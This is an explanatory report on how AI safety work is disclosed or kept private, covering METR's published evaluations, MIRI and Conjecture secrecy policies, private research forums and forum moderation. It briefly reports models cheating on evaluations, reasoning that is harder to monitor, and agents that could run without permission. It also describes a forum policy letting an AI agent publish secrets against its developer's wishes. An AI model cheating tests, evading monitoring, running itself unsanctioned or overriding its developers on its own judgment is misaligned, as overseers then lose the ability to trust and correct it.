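METR now publishes far more than ARC Evals did in 2023. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's policy is to publish an estimate for any public model once it has one it can stand behind. Anyone can download the raw data and analysis code. METR keeps some of the tasks private and explains its procedure in general terms. It picks a suitable program to turn the model into an agent, adjusts the program on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger set. People and language models look for cheating before METR calculates the result, which usually takes at least a week or two.

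METR has also given up one precaution from 2023. A reader of Christiano's post feared that companies would compete for the best score on a test of dangerous abilities, and suggested publishing only the highest score any model achieved on each task. ARC Evals replied that its report gave the number of agents that completed each task, which also made models hard to compare. METR's chart now shows a time horizon for each named model. This makes the trend much clearer, but also gives companies a ranking they could compete on.

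The chart reaches many people who don't build AI. *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, calls the chart "Exhibit A" for exponential growth in AI's abilities. Forecasters extend the chart's line to predict when AI will be able to do months or years of work. At least one government unit uses Hawk, METR's free software for running evaluations at large scale.

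Outside researchers have used the data to check METR's conclusions. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks taking a person two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Getting from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart. He could not have found this if METR had published only its headline figures.

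METR's estimates also change with its choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, so a forecaster who relied on the old chart would have seen slower progress in the same models.

METR's newest tests show more of what AI does badly. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update on the abilities that matter for automating AI research, which they said were becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the results. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff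 considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Such results can help companies as well as critics, since they show researchers what to improve next. They also discourage readers from assuming that an AI that can write software for days must have good judgment. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks many people have made a similar mistake. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside their companies to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can finish.

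Christiano worried mainly about people who underestimate AI. If Naam is right, publication has also led some people to overestimate it, and more detailed publication is correcting them. An exaggerated chart could do harm by attracting investors or alarming the public. METR's work has informed outsiders, as Christiano hoped, but its known uses don't show whether it has made governments more careful as much as it has made companies more ambitious.

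### Disclosing what unreleased models can do

METR's chart covers public models, but companies have better ones that they haven't released. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who runs a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, argued that companies should tell the public what those models can do. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he guessed that companies usually announced a new ability three to nine months after achieving it, and he expected the gap to grow as AI approached the level of the best human experts. A few dozen people would then have to decide whether the most powerful AI in the world was safe, and nobody outside could check their reasoning. Even if they decided correctly, they would have so much power that they would be tempted to keep it.

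Kokotajlo used to think openness would make companies race harder. He changed his mind because he came to believe they were already racing about as hard as they could. He also expected the Chinese government to find out what American companies were doing whether or not the American public knew. Soviet spies found out about the Manhattan Project's work even though it was hidden from Congress.

He suggested that once a company's AI reached certain scores, the company should post its best internal results on a public leaderboard, give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models it was using, and publish its reasons for thinking those models were safe. He did not want companies to release the models for anyone to download. He conceded that his plan would let some dangerous people learn things sooner, but thought company leaders and officials would exaggerate this harm.

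Someone replied that he had considered the wrong rivals. American companies probably can't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so they would learn a lot from his disclosures. A high score would show that an approach was worth pursuing and help competitors raise money for it. Outside access to a better model would let them train their own models on its answers. The objector thought these disclosures would greatly speed up other companies and developers of freely downloadable models.

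A supporter of disclosure answered that this explains why no company would want to go first, but a rule for all of them might have a different effect. Rivals would catch up faster, but that matters for safety mainly if a company with a bigger lead would use more of the extra time for precautions. The supporter also thought that people in the industry and their investors mostly knew already what the models could do. The public didn't, and without a credible source anyone could dismiss the warnings as hype. The objector found this fairly persuasive, but added that careful companies may also be the ones that guard their secrets best, so forcing them to share could help the reckless ones most.

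The objection is much stronger against some of Kokotajlo's proposals than others. A rival that collects enough of a model's answers can copy the model's behaviour, so wide access is risky even with monitoring. Publishing a score encourages a rival but helps little with the engineering. Publishing an argument that a model is safe helps even less, unless the argument explains how the company trained the model.

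In 2026, some companies tried a more limited arrangement, showing their internal models to METR, which published what it could. METR's first Frontier Risk Report, which covered unreleased models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concluded that the companies' own agents could plausibly start running without permission on a small scale, but could not hide a large operation from an active investigation. A longer study of Anthropic followed in November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the study's main finding, that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the increase to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

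The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump in ability with no lasting change in the pace of progress. The acceleration becomes clear once the unreleased models are included. Kokotajlo feared that companies would hide this kind of fact. Publishing it may also encourage the race that his critics fear, since a rival that learns how much AI has sped up Anthropic's research has a new reason to automate its own.

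Anthropic removed some of the findings that mattered most to METR's conclusions, including the analysis of what might slow progress. That analysis would be useful to a competitor, but outsiders also need it to judge how long the acceleration will last. OpenAI had similar power over METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the text, and the company could have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

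## Can alignment research be shared without being made public?

People who trust each other can share alignment research privately, and some organisations have written rules for doing so. Sharing it privately across the whole field is much harder because most of the field's members have never met, and no widely used system for doing so seems to exist. The best-known attempt at closed research, at MIRI, ended with its leaders saying that the work had largely failed, though outsiders can't tell whether secrecy caused the failure.

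### MIRI's closed research

In November 2018, MIRI announced that most of its results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. Nate Soares, its executive director at the time, explained this "nondisclosed-by-default" policy in *2018 Update*.

The projects MIRI was most excited about had started in 2017 and included a search for an alternative to gradient descent, which trains nearly all modern AI by making many small corrections. MIRI wanted a method that produced systems people could understand from the start, even if it was slower. Soares guessed that most outsiders would see no practical use in the work.

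He still wanted to keep it private because he could not predict where it would lead, which he explained with two comparisons. In interval arithmetic, a computer tracks an upper and a lower bound for each number to show how large the error could be. This makes calculations safer but no faster, so publishing it could not speed up AI. Probability theory alone can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but the inventors of machine learning relied on it heavily. MIRI should spread its ideas as widely as possible if they were like interval arithmetic, but publishing them might do harm if they were more like probability theory, and it could take years to find out which they were.

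Soares thought this danger was smaller if AGI was close, since a new theory would have little time to influence how people built it. But MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

Soares's other reasons were about how researchers think. MIRI had been checking ideas for danger before colleagues could discuss them freely, and some researchers had begun to avoid having ideas they would need to check. They reported thinking more freely at MIRI retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the room. The new policy let them have an idea first and decide later whether it was safe to publish. Soares also wanted them to spend less time explaining half-formed thoughts to people who, in his experience, misunderstood MIRI's papers anyway. He compared those thoughts to Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks, which most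 scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations.

The evidence for freer thinking came from the researchers' own reports, and MIRI did not say whether they had produced better ideas. Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism, and people working on the same problems elsewhere would lose a collaborator. He still expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research overall.

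Readers on LessWrong were divided. One found the argument about focus convincing but thought the policy was very bad for building a field. Someone who worked on biological threats recognised the burden of keeping what one thinks about separate from what one can discuss. A student planning a dissertation on limiting what AI agents do feared spending years rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Another reader pointed out that people who might join MIRI in five years were learning from its published work now, and suggested that MIRI post rough notes once it was confident they were safe.

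In a separate discussion, a critic worried about funding work that nobody could inspect. The critic argued that an organisation that publishes nothing may have dangerous secrets, but it may also have failed to produce anything publishable, or enjoy believing that its secrets are exciting. Someone with mixed feelings about MIRI's policy of not publishing replied that they did not suspect MIRI of abusing it.

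Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called MIRI's decision the most extreme reaction so far to worries about open research. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the decision was useful at least because others could learn from its consequences.

### What happened to the research

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", because neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI's researchers had also been moving too slowly for the time they thought was left. Some staff moved to other projects or left, while others tried to rescue the work.

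Secrecy could have contributed to any of these problems. For example, an outside critic might have found a flaw in the theory sooner. But ambitious research often fails when done openly too, and there is no open version of MIRI's project to compare it with. Outsiders also can't look for flaws without seeing the work.

Difficulty raising money, one of the drawbacks Soares predicted, did not seem to hurt MIRI much. In 2020, MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy alone and decided not to hold its usual winter fundraiser. It continued to publish some theoretical work, including a new mathematical framework for describing agents, but warned that this work was not representative of its unpublished research.

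During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee giving a personal opinion said that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. This is a frank assessment from someone who had reason to be generous, though the employee didn't say what part secrecy played.

In January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It had shifted its priorities during 2023 because it had lost hope that alignment research would succeed in time, and because the public and politicians had taken extinction risk more seriously than it expected. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, an aim that later led to its draft treaties. One staff member dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best.

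The announcement did not present this as a judgment on closed research. But an organisation that wants to persuade governments has to explain its reasoning in public, and MIRI said that candid communication was generally a good default. It had already begun to release more of its thinking, including a 2017 document by Yudkowsky that it had long meant to release. The document had stayed private because nobody managed to revise it to MIRI's satisfaction, so work can stay unpublished for reasons other than danger.

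### Conjecture's three levels

MIRI explained its reasons at length but gave few details of how the rule worked from day to day. Conjecture published its own rules in July 2022 so that outsiders could hold it to them. It also hoped that organisations with similar rules would find it easier to trust each other.

Conjecture was mainly worried about how many people would know its secrets. If each person has a probability *p* of keeping all of them, and people's failures are independent, the probability that *n* people all keep them is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. Conjecture gave results for 30 people, and the same formula works for smaller groups.

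| Each person's chance of keeping the secrets | 5 people | 10 people | 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 4% |

Conjecture therefore tried to keep each secret within a small group. Its staff had to label every project secret, private or public:

- Only people named on a written list may know about a secret project. The list can include outsiders.
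- Named groups may know about a private project, such as everyone at Conjecture and at another safety organisation.
- Anyone may know about a public project, though staff should still use judgment about promoting it.

The written list for a secret project also records any details its members have agreed to share more widely. An "infohazard coordinator", at first the company's chief executive, Connor Leahy, has access to every secret and private project. When a project starts, its leader and the coordinator choose its level of secrecy. Anyone can ask for a project to be secret, and Leahy must give a good reason to refuse. Work that could conceivably improve AI capabilities should start as secret.

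Conjecture's rules make it much easier to restrict access to a project than to widen it. All members of a secret project and the coordinator must agree before it can become private. Making a private project public requires the agreement of all its members and a strong majority of a panel of trusted outsiders, so any one member can block publication indefinitely. Conjecture was still choosing the panel, and was considering Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano among others. Something public can be made secret, but Conjecture warns that this can draw attention to it.

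Anyone who leaks on purpose is fired, even if they are one of the company's leaders. Leahy decides whether a leak was deliberate. If he is the suspect, the next person in line decides. The company is more lenient about honest mistakes because it wants people to report them.

In one example Conjecture gives its staff, someone at a social event describes an idea close to a secret project. The employee may listen but can't discuss the project, even if they may never meet that person again. Conjecture also tells staff to prefer conversation to written messages, remember that shared documents keep their old versions, and avoid boasting to romantic partners. It recognised that secrecy could isolate employees whose friends were mostly colleagues, and that isolated people leak more. It considered giving everyone some work they could talk about, but did not promise to.

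Some of the policy's advice is hard to reconcile. Under the policy, employees who are asked directly should admit they are keeping something back, but the list of good habits includes not implying that infohazards exist. The policy mainly covers leaks by insiders, particularly accidental ones, and leaves protection against spies to other rules.

One reader objected that Conjecture had published a process rather than a way to decide which ideas were dangerous and why. The document gives five examples of presumed hazards and otherwise leaves that decision to the coordinator and project leaders. The reader wondered whether Conjecture had more detailed criteria that it kept secret.

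This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to copy the policy, because two organisations could follow the same steps and reach opposite decisions about every project. A process can still be useful without good criteria, because a worried employee knows whom to ask and has a safe place to keep an idea until someone has thought about it. Conjecture also wanted people to be able to ask for secrecy without losing "social capital" or feeling awkward.

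### Promises between organisations

Soares proposed a network of researchers who promise not to use their insights to advance capabilities. It would have to solve the same problems without an employer. A commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* suggested how it might work. Researchers would publish until they felt they were making real progress, then work only with people who had signed confidentiality agreements, legally binding or based on honour. The network would keep a central list of trusted people and organisations, agree on levels of security, and perhaps run a forum that was not on the public internet. The commenter expected this to slow research down and thought the field would have to accept that.

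An agreement based on honour depends on people caring about their reputations. Conjecture thought this was enough in a field as small as alignment, where a known leaker would struggle to find collaborators. Such an agreement becomes less reliable as the field grows. The network would also be large, and by Conjecture's formula, 100 people who are each 99% reliable have only a 37% chance of keeping every secret. Telling each member very little could improve the odds, but the network would then lose much of the benefit of having many members.

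Another commenter feared that such promises would change who builds the most powerful AI. If the researchers most worried about alignment held back, the fastest progress would come from teams that like to share and believe more capable AI will be aligned automatically. Someone else pointed out that a network with very good alignment techniques might become able to build AI far more powerful than anyone else's, and would need to decide in advance what to do if that happened.

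Members would also disagree about what is dangerous. *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* asks researchers not to repeat ideas that colleagues share in confidence, even ideas they find harmless or silly. If people feel free to repeat whatever they consider harmless, the post argues, either the dangerous ideas will leak or nobody will confide in anyone who thinks differently.

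As an exception to the rule, researchers may discuss anything they already knew or later discover for themselves. Otherwise, a stranger could forbid someone from ever mentioning birds by declaring birds an exfohazard. Under the rule, telling researchers a secret makes them no more likely to spread it than they were before.

One reader thought the rule gave strangers a veto. Suppose Alice tells a researcher about her work, and Bob, who is not involved, considers it dangerous. The reader asked why the researcher should defer to Bob, when some people think almost everything is dangerous. Tamsin Leake replied that only the opinion of the person who shared the idea counts, so the decision is Alice's. The post's author confirmed this, and the reader withdrew the objection. On this reading, the rule is close to the ordinary duty to keep a confidence. The author thought it still needed stating, because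 people may keep a friend's personal secret but feel free to ignore a claim about danger that they believe is false.

The discussion also produced a version that limits how long the duty to keep quiet lasts. If a researcher would have found the idea alone a week later, the duty lasts a week. This is fairer, but the researcher has to guess when they would have had an idea they have already heard, and someone eager to publish will tend to guess early. The post notes a similar problem with its own exception, since a half-remembered secret may lead someone to "discover" it independently.

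### Forums with restricted readers

If promises between individuals are hard to manage, a website could enforce some of the limits. The LessWrong post on self-censorship proposed letting authors hide a post from anyone who was not logged in or had too little karma (points earned from other people's votes). The writer did not expect this to keep serious secrets, but hoped that a little obscurity would make people more comfortable discussing already-public ideas that they did not want to advertise.

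The same post suggested that trusted groups publish an email address where outsiders could send capabilities ideas. The groups could require a working demonstration to discourage cranks. Senders would not get access to what the groups knew.

*Private alignment research sharing and coordination* describes a stricter platform. Members would need explicit approval to read anything, and only a handful could see the most sensitive material. Contracts would back up the technical limits on access, because large organisations would want a legal guarantee before sharing private work. The proposal accepts that far fewer people would take part than on the Alignment Forum.

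pi rogers, a LessWrong user, wanted to remove the need to trust whoever runs the website. Each member would publish an encryption key that anyone could use to lock a message, and keep the matching key that unlocks it. An author would choose the readers, and the author's own computer would lock the post for each of them. The site would store only locked text, so somebody who broke into its server could not read the posts.

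Each design protects against a different kind of reader:

| Restriction | Whom it could stop | Whom it would not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Logged-in readers only | Search engines and casual visitors | Anyone willing to open an account |
| Minimum karma | New accounts | A patient member with bad intentions |
| Approval for each reader | Most outsiders | An approved reader who leaks |
| Encrypted posts | The site's staff and people who hack its server | An approved reader who leaks |

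A site could also record who opens each post and cap the number of readers. This might help identify a leaker, but any reader can take a screenshot, photograph the screen or remember the idea.

Even a well-designed private forum might attract the people it is meant to keep out. A commenter on *publishing alignment research and exfohazards* doubted that any forum could resist the intelligence agencies of a major power. If the commenter is right, a private forum might hide its members' ideas from everyone except the most capable and dangerous readers. A participant in the EA Forum discussion *Should the forum have posts or comments only viewable by…* said that anyone can get past a login requirement by opening an account, and that hiding a discussion may encourage people to look for it.

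These objections are strongest against using a forum for the few ideas that a government would want to steal. For ordinary research, it may be enough to limit how many people see an idea. Weak barriers can do that, and may also keep posts out of companies' training data. *Consider keeping your threat models private* discusses the worry that models will be trained on descriptions of new ways AI could cause harm, and suggests sending these descriptions privately to the people best placed to respond.

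The post acknowledges that researchers outside the main organisations would then know less about the risks that leading groups take most seriously. A karma limit has a similar effect on newcomers, who have had little time to earn karma. Karma also measures popularity, which is a poor guide to whether someone can keep a secret.

None of these designs seems to have become a forum that alignment researchers regularly use. In May 2024, Leake complained that there was still nowhere suitable to share research privately. LessWrong lets authors share an unpublished draft with people they choose, which works for a few colleagues but doesn't help an author find strangers who could improve the work. Leake also conceded that the feature letting authors choose each post's readers would be hard to build. Low participation may be the larger obstacle, since researchers have little reason to check a forum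 where almost nobody posts.

### What the companies hold back

Hundreds of researchers at the companies that build the largest models already share unpublished work under contract, which is the kind of arrangement these proposals try to create. The companies still publish a good deal of safety research, but they decide what to release, and danger is only one of their reasons for withholding work.

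OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, design and training method, citing competition and safety. Anthropic said the same year that it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress.

Google DeepMind's reasons appear to be more commercial. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Current and former staff told the newspaper that the company had become reluctant to share innovations that competitors could use, or results that made its Gemini models look worse than rival models.

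Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* dates the tighter controls at DeepMind and OpenAI to around 2022, when the companies were starting to sell products and racing harder. A former OpenAI employee described a huge review operation, with policy, communications and legal staff searching papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, the employee said, and the process affected which projects people were willing to start. This is one anonymous account, but the motive it describes differs from Conjecture's policy, which covers dangerous information and specifically excludes bad publicity as a reason for secrecy.

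It is often impossible to tell whether a company withholds a training method to prevent harm or to protect its business, because a method that would help a dangerous project would usually help a competitor too. The company's handling of safety results is more informative. If it cared only about danger, it would publish evidence that its models misbehave while keeping its training methods private, whereas a company protecting its image would withhold both.

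AI companies had a mixed record of disclosure in 2026. OpenAI publicly reported an unflattering finding, that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Anthropic let METR study its unreleased models, then removed some of the analysis that outsiders needed to judge METR's conclusions. Daniel Tan guesses that companies are withholding alignment findings because the findings reveal too much about how they train their models, which would fit a commercial motive.

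Whether private sharing can help depends on why a result is withheld. A company that fears misuse might show the result to a network of careful researchers under a confidentiality agreement. But if it fears its competitors, it has little reason to join a network that includes their staff, even though those staff would need the result to make the other leading models safer.

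## What have forum moderators done about capabilities posts?

Alignment researchers mostly post where anyone can read, because they have no private forum that people use. Moderators of LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum have powers they could use to stop capabilities posts. However, none of the three sites has a known rule against such posts, and there is no known case of a moderator removing one because it might speed up AI. As far as outsiders can tell, moderators have left the decision to authors and to the people who vote and comment.

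### The written rules

The EA Forum comes closest to having a rule. Its *Guide to norms on the Forum* lists what moderators discourage and "may delete or edit out", including "Information hazards that concern us". The same item appears in an older guide, *How to use the Forum*, and was still in the norms guide in May 2026. The item doesn't mention AI, but on Bostrom's broad definition of an information hazard, it could cover a training trick as easily as a recipe for a virus. The word "us" leaves the choice to the moderators.

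If moderators remove something, they tell the author and are willing to discuss whether a revised version would be acceptable. Anyone can appeal. This process could suit a capabilities idea fairly well, since an author might cut the training details and keep the argument. However, while moderators check a new member's first post, an established member's post goes up at once, so people may have copied it by the time a moderator objects. The moderators also describe themselves as "pretty light on moderation" and don't remove everything that readers report.

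LessWrong's written rules are more permissive. Its FAQ welcomes posts on "practically any topic", though the site reserves the right to remove spam, criminal material and, very occasionally, anything that seriously threatens its long-term values, mission and culture. When a reader asked in 2019 what this last category meant, a team member replied that they expected even to consider such a removal extremely rarely. They thought it more honest not to promise never to delete anything, because they could imagine cases where they would regret that promise. A moderator might try to use this clause to remove a post they believed would bring dangerous AI closer, but the team member didn't mention AI.

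According to LessWrong's page for posts about information hazards, the label is for discussing the subject, not for "actual Information Hazards themselves". The page also includes a warning that excessive controls on information have their own dangers. This advice is about using a label, so an author with a worrying idea will learn little from it.

On the Alignment Forum, approval controls who may post directly, but it doesn't involve a check of each post.

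### What moderators can do to a post

Most of LessWrong's moderation tools change how many people notice a post, and few of them stop a determined reader from finding it.

| Action | Who can still read the post | Usual reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a new user's post | People who browse the public log of rejected posts | Spam or poor quality |
| Keep it off the front page | Anyone who changes a setting, has a link or visits the author's page | Politics, recent events, community matters |
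| Leave it off the Alignment Forum | All LessWrong readers | Not technical alignment work |
| Make it unlisted | Anyone with the link | A milder alternative to deletion |
| Delete it | The author and the moderators | Spam or illegal material |

Moderators' usual reasons for rejecting posts have little to do with dangerous ideas. In 2023, when many new users were arriving, LessWrong's *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* compared the site to a university, which has to turn some applicants away, and discussed how good a post had to be to appear on the site. A moderator who rejected a newcomer's post as dangerous would also put it in the public log, where people could still read it.

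To reach the front page, a post should be relevant to the site's main interests, not be about recent events, and try to explain rather than persuade. A clear account of a new training method would easily meet these criteria. One member has described keeping a post off the front page as "soft censorship", but there is no sign that moderators have done this to capabilities ideas.

Moderators probably affect the spread of ideas most by choosing which posts to promote. Each week they pick about three posts to email to subscribers. The email had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025, and typically over half opened it. If a post seemed risky, the moderators could choose another without having to explain the decision to its author. The FAQ says they look for posts that are well written, insightful, instructive or otherwise important, but doesn't say whether they consider harm.

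A moderator can also privately ask an author for changes. This is the gentlest option and may be the best one for a dangerous idea, since it attracts no attention, but outsiders would therefore be unlikely to hear about it.

### What the public record shows

The moderation decisions that LessWrong has explained at length are mostly about how users behave. The site's index of these posts, *LW Moderation*, includes the ban of a user who harassed others with mass downvotes and the 2025 ban of a long-standing member, Said Achmiz, which drew about 400 comments. None of the first 15 titles in the index mentions capabilities or hazardous information.

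LessWrong also keeps a public log of deletions. A short stretch of the log from the summer of 2024 lists ten deleted comments. Two are marked as deleted by their authors, one was a duplicate, and the other seven have no reason listed. Ten comments are far too few to show what moderators do in general, and even a complete log would not show this if most entries lacked a reason.

A lack of documented cases is also weaker evidence than it looks. Conjecture warned its staff that making something secret can draw attention to it, and a moderator who removed a dangerous post would have the same reason not to explain why. Discreet removals would therefore leave much the same record as no removals at all.

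Moderators may have quietly removed some capabilities posts, but the posts that remain on LessWrong show that they have had no general policy of doing so. Leake complained in 2024 that people were casually posting interpretability and other technical research there, which they could not have done if moderators had been removing it. The post on the early-exit method for language models also stayed up, including its training procedure and its claim that the method saves computation.

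The team has shown restraint, but its members may still see danger in capabilities posts. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, partly defended Leake's argument in a comment. LessWrong's staff mostly speak for themselves and don't try to present an agreed position, so his comment was a personal opinion and didn't set a rule about what people may post.

### The precedent of Roko's basilisk

The best-known case of LessWrong suppressing an idea involved a supposed danger to readers, not AI capabilities. In July 2010, a user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped to create it. On this argument, just reading the post could put someone at risk. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of the idea, which became known as "Roko's basilisk". The ban lasted about five years.

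Roko's basilisk was supposed to harm the people who read about it. In the terms Yudkowsky later used, it was an alleged infohazard, while a capabilities idea is an exfohazard. Someone who doesn't believe in the basilisk has no reason to fear it, but a useful training method works even for people who think AI is harmless.

The ban failed to keep the idea quiet and made the basilisk famous far beyond LessWrong. It also made the idea harder to refute, and one member who thought the argument was wrong complained that people could not discuss why. Another member thought the site was no worse without the material, but that fear and uncertainty about what moderators might delete next did harm. This member spent half an hour trying to think of another topic with similar features and couldn't. They were willing to bet $500 against $50 that LessWrong would not ban another topic in the next 20 months,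 apart from obvious cases such as threats and spam.

Deleting a capabilities post might draw less attention than deleting the post about Roko's basilisk did. The basilisk spread because it made a good story, and few journalists would retell a deleted post about how to set a network's starting values. But the people who would notice that deletion are the ones who could use the idea, so the deletion could still do more damage.

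Two years later, Yudkowsky tried to write down the rules he had been following. His *meta deletion policy* (2012) introduced a draft that covered spam, harassment, trolls and information hazards. One reader said the section on hazards specifically excluded mental health as a reason for deletion, so it was unclear whether the section covered the basilisk. Another pointed out that a general clause let moderators delete whatever they thought they should, which made the other clauses more or less redundant.

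The draft used a Pokémon episode as an example of how reporting a hazard can spread it. The episode's flashing colours had made hundreds of Japanese children ill, and the draft claimed that most of the 685 taken to hospital had seen the flashes on the news rather than in the programme. Readers checked and found an account in which 618 had gone to hospital within about 40 minutes of the broadcast, before news programmes replayed the scene. Yudkowsky said he would try to correct the mistake. It was small, but it exaggerated the harm done by repeating the hazard, and readers caught it because the draft was public.

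Some readers thought the policy was ordinary. One reader wanted Yudkowsky to adopt an informal, largely hands-off policy instead. This reader had run a mailing list for years with no written rules, blocking only spam and the occasional completely off-topic post, and nothing particularly bad had happened in its first decade. The reader attributed their disagreement with Yudkowsky to differences in values and personality that discussion would not resolve.

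### Votes, comments and holding back

With no rule to enforce, forum members put pressure on each other, most simply by voting. LessWrong asks people to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want less of, and votes from members with more karma count for more. Posts with low scores soon disappear from the main list.

Votes are poorly suited to stopping dangerous ideas. Readers tend to upvote technical ideas they recognise as new and correct, so those ideas reach more people. The ideas they downvote as confused were unlikely to help anybody build anything. To bury a good idea, readers would have to downvote it despite recognising its value.

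A high score for a post that calls for secrecy also doesn't show that readers agreed with it, since they may only have wanted to see it debated. Lawrence Chan wrote some of the longest criticism of Leake's post and rejected its conclusion, as he said most commenters did. He still upvoted it because he thought many people in AI safety shared Leake's attitude and that it was good to "hash it out in public". He also agreed with parts of it, including that some research labelled as alignment is basically capabilities research and that the people doing it should perhaps stop.

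One commenter in the same discussion was more direct, writing that people should keep working but stop talking where those building dangerous AI could hear them. The commenter suggested that Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, consider publishing nothing more, or only useless versions of his work. Someone else replied that hardly anybody is trying to do something they expect to destroy the world. If so, it probably helps to tell developers that they can look inside their models for signs of a plot, and where to look.

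Nanda did not take the advice and has continued to post on LessWrong, including several widely read essays on interpretability. Such public criticism probably has little effect on an established researcher who has already thought about the question and disagrees. It may affect newcomers more, who are less sure of themselves and, in Nanda's view, already worry too much.

Critics also have trouble giving evidence without spreading the ideas they want kept private. One reader who agreed with Leake said they would give examples of things people should never have published, but that doing so would defeat the purpose. Chan had asked for such examples. Forum users can check an accusation of rudeness by reading the thread, but people who call a post too dangerous usually give no evidence, so its author can easily ignore them.

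Self-restraint by authors is probably the most common form of enforcement. It is probably also the hardest to observe, because the forums have no record of what people decided not to write. Some authors drop a line of thought, some show a draft to a few friends, and some post with a warning at the top.

### Requests for an official policy

Vanessa Kosoy asked for a shared policy on AI infohazards in 2020, and others have since asked for ways to limit who reads a post. There is no known official reply from the forums that sets out such a policy.

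One objection is that censorship conflicts with LessWrong's purpose. The site describes itself as a place for curiosity and truth-seeking, open to unusual ideas. A critic of Leake's post argued that civilisation needs its best people to do their best thinking about AI, and that they can't do so under "paranoid secrecy". The critic also doubted that anyone could decide who counts as a "trusted alignment researcher" in a way that was principled and not self-serving. This argument is strong against banning a subject but weaker against a narrow request, such as asking people to consult someone before they post a tested method for training models more cheaply.

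Even a narrow policy would need some agreement about which topics are dangerous, and the forums don't have it. When a reader asked Leake which kinds of alignment research were safe to publish, Leake's list included decision theory and "embedded agency", the study of how an agent can reason about a world that it is part of. Two people who broadly share Leake's worries disagreed. One replied that merely using the word "agency" about AI makes capabilities progress. The other thought that embedded agency could be harmful because a working version would be so useful.

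A rule's precision might also do harm. In the 2019 discussion of LessWrong's removal policy, a reader suggested that moderators might have good reason to stay vague, since a list of forbidden things can help adversaries find what the moderators don't know how to detect. For capabilities, the list itself could be useful, because if LessWrong announced that it removes posts about a particular training method, every reader would learn that serious people expect the method to work.

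The forums have been much more willing to write detailed rules about AI-generated text than about capabilities posts. In July 2026, the EA Forum (2026) began automatically labelling posts by their score on Pangram, an AI-text detector. Authors had been disclosing their AI use badly. Some added unnecessary notes, while others claimed to have substantially edited posts they had barely touched. LessWrong also runs a detector. One of its moderators was willing to look at AI-edited drafts before publication, because people had been surprisingly bad at judging whether they stood behind such text.

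Moderators can enforce these rules because software lets them check posts quickly and fairly reliably. No program can determine whether an idea will bring dangerous AI closer, and experts disagree about the same post. But if authors misjudge something as simple as whether they endorse their own words, they may well misjudge the consequences of publishing too. Moderators could offer to look at worrying drafts, which would take some time but would not require them to ban anything.

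### The exception for AI agents

In March 2025, LessWrong adopted a policy on AI-written text that normally requires an AI agent to work with a human who puts real effort into the post and vouches for it. However, an agent may post without a human if it has information that is not widely known and believes, after thinking it through, that publication will substantially increase the chance of a good future for humanity. It may publish such information "even if someone would prefer that it be kept secret".

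Under the policy, an agent that is unsure whether the exception applies, or whether its information would make the world better or worse, should contact a moderator. The exception is more likely to apply to an AI that is the only copy of itself, is at or beyond what most experts think AI can do, and is not publicly known to exist. This describes a secret model inside a company, so the exception seems to be mainly for whistleblowing. For example, an AI could reveal that its developer had built something far more powerful than anyone outside knew.

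One reader wanted the exception to cover information that would help animals or AIs themselves. Another thought it already covered this, since many humans care about animals and AIs. LessWrong later replaced its rules for human authors who use AI, but left the section on agents unchanged.

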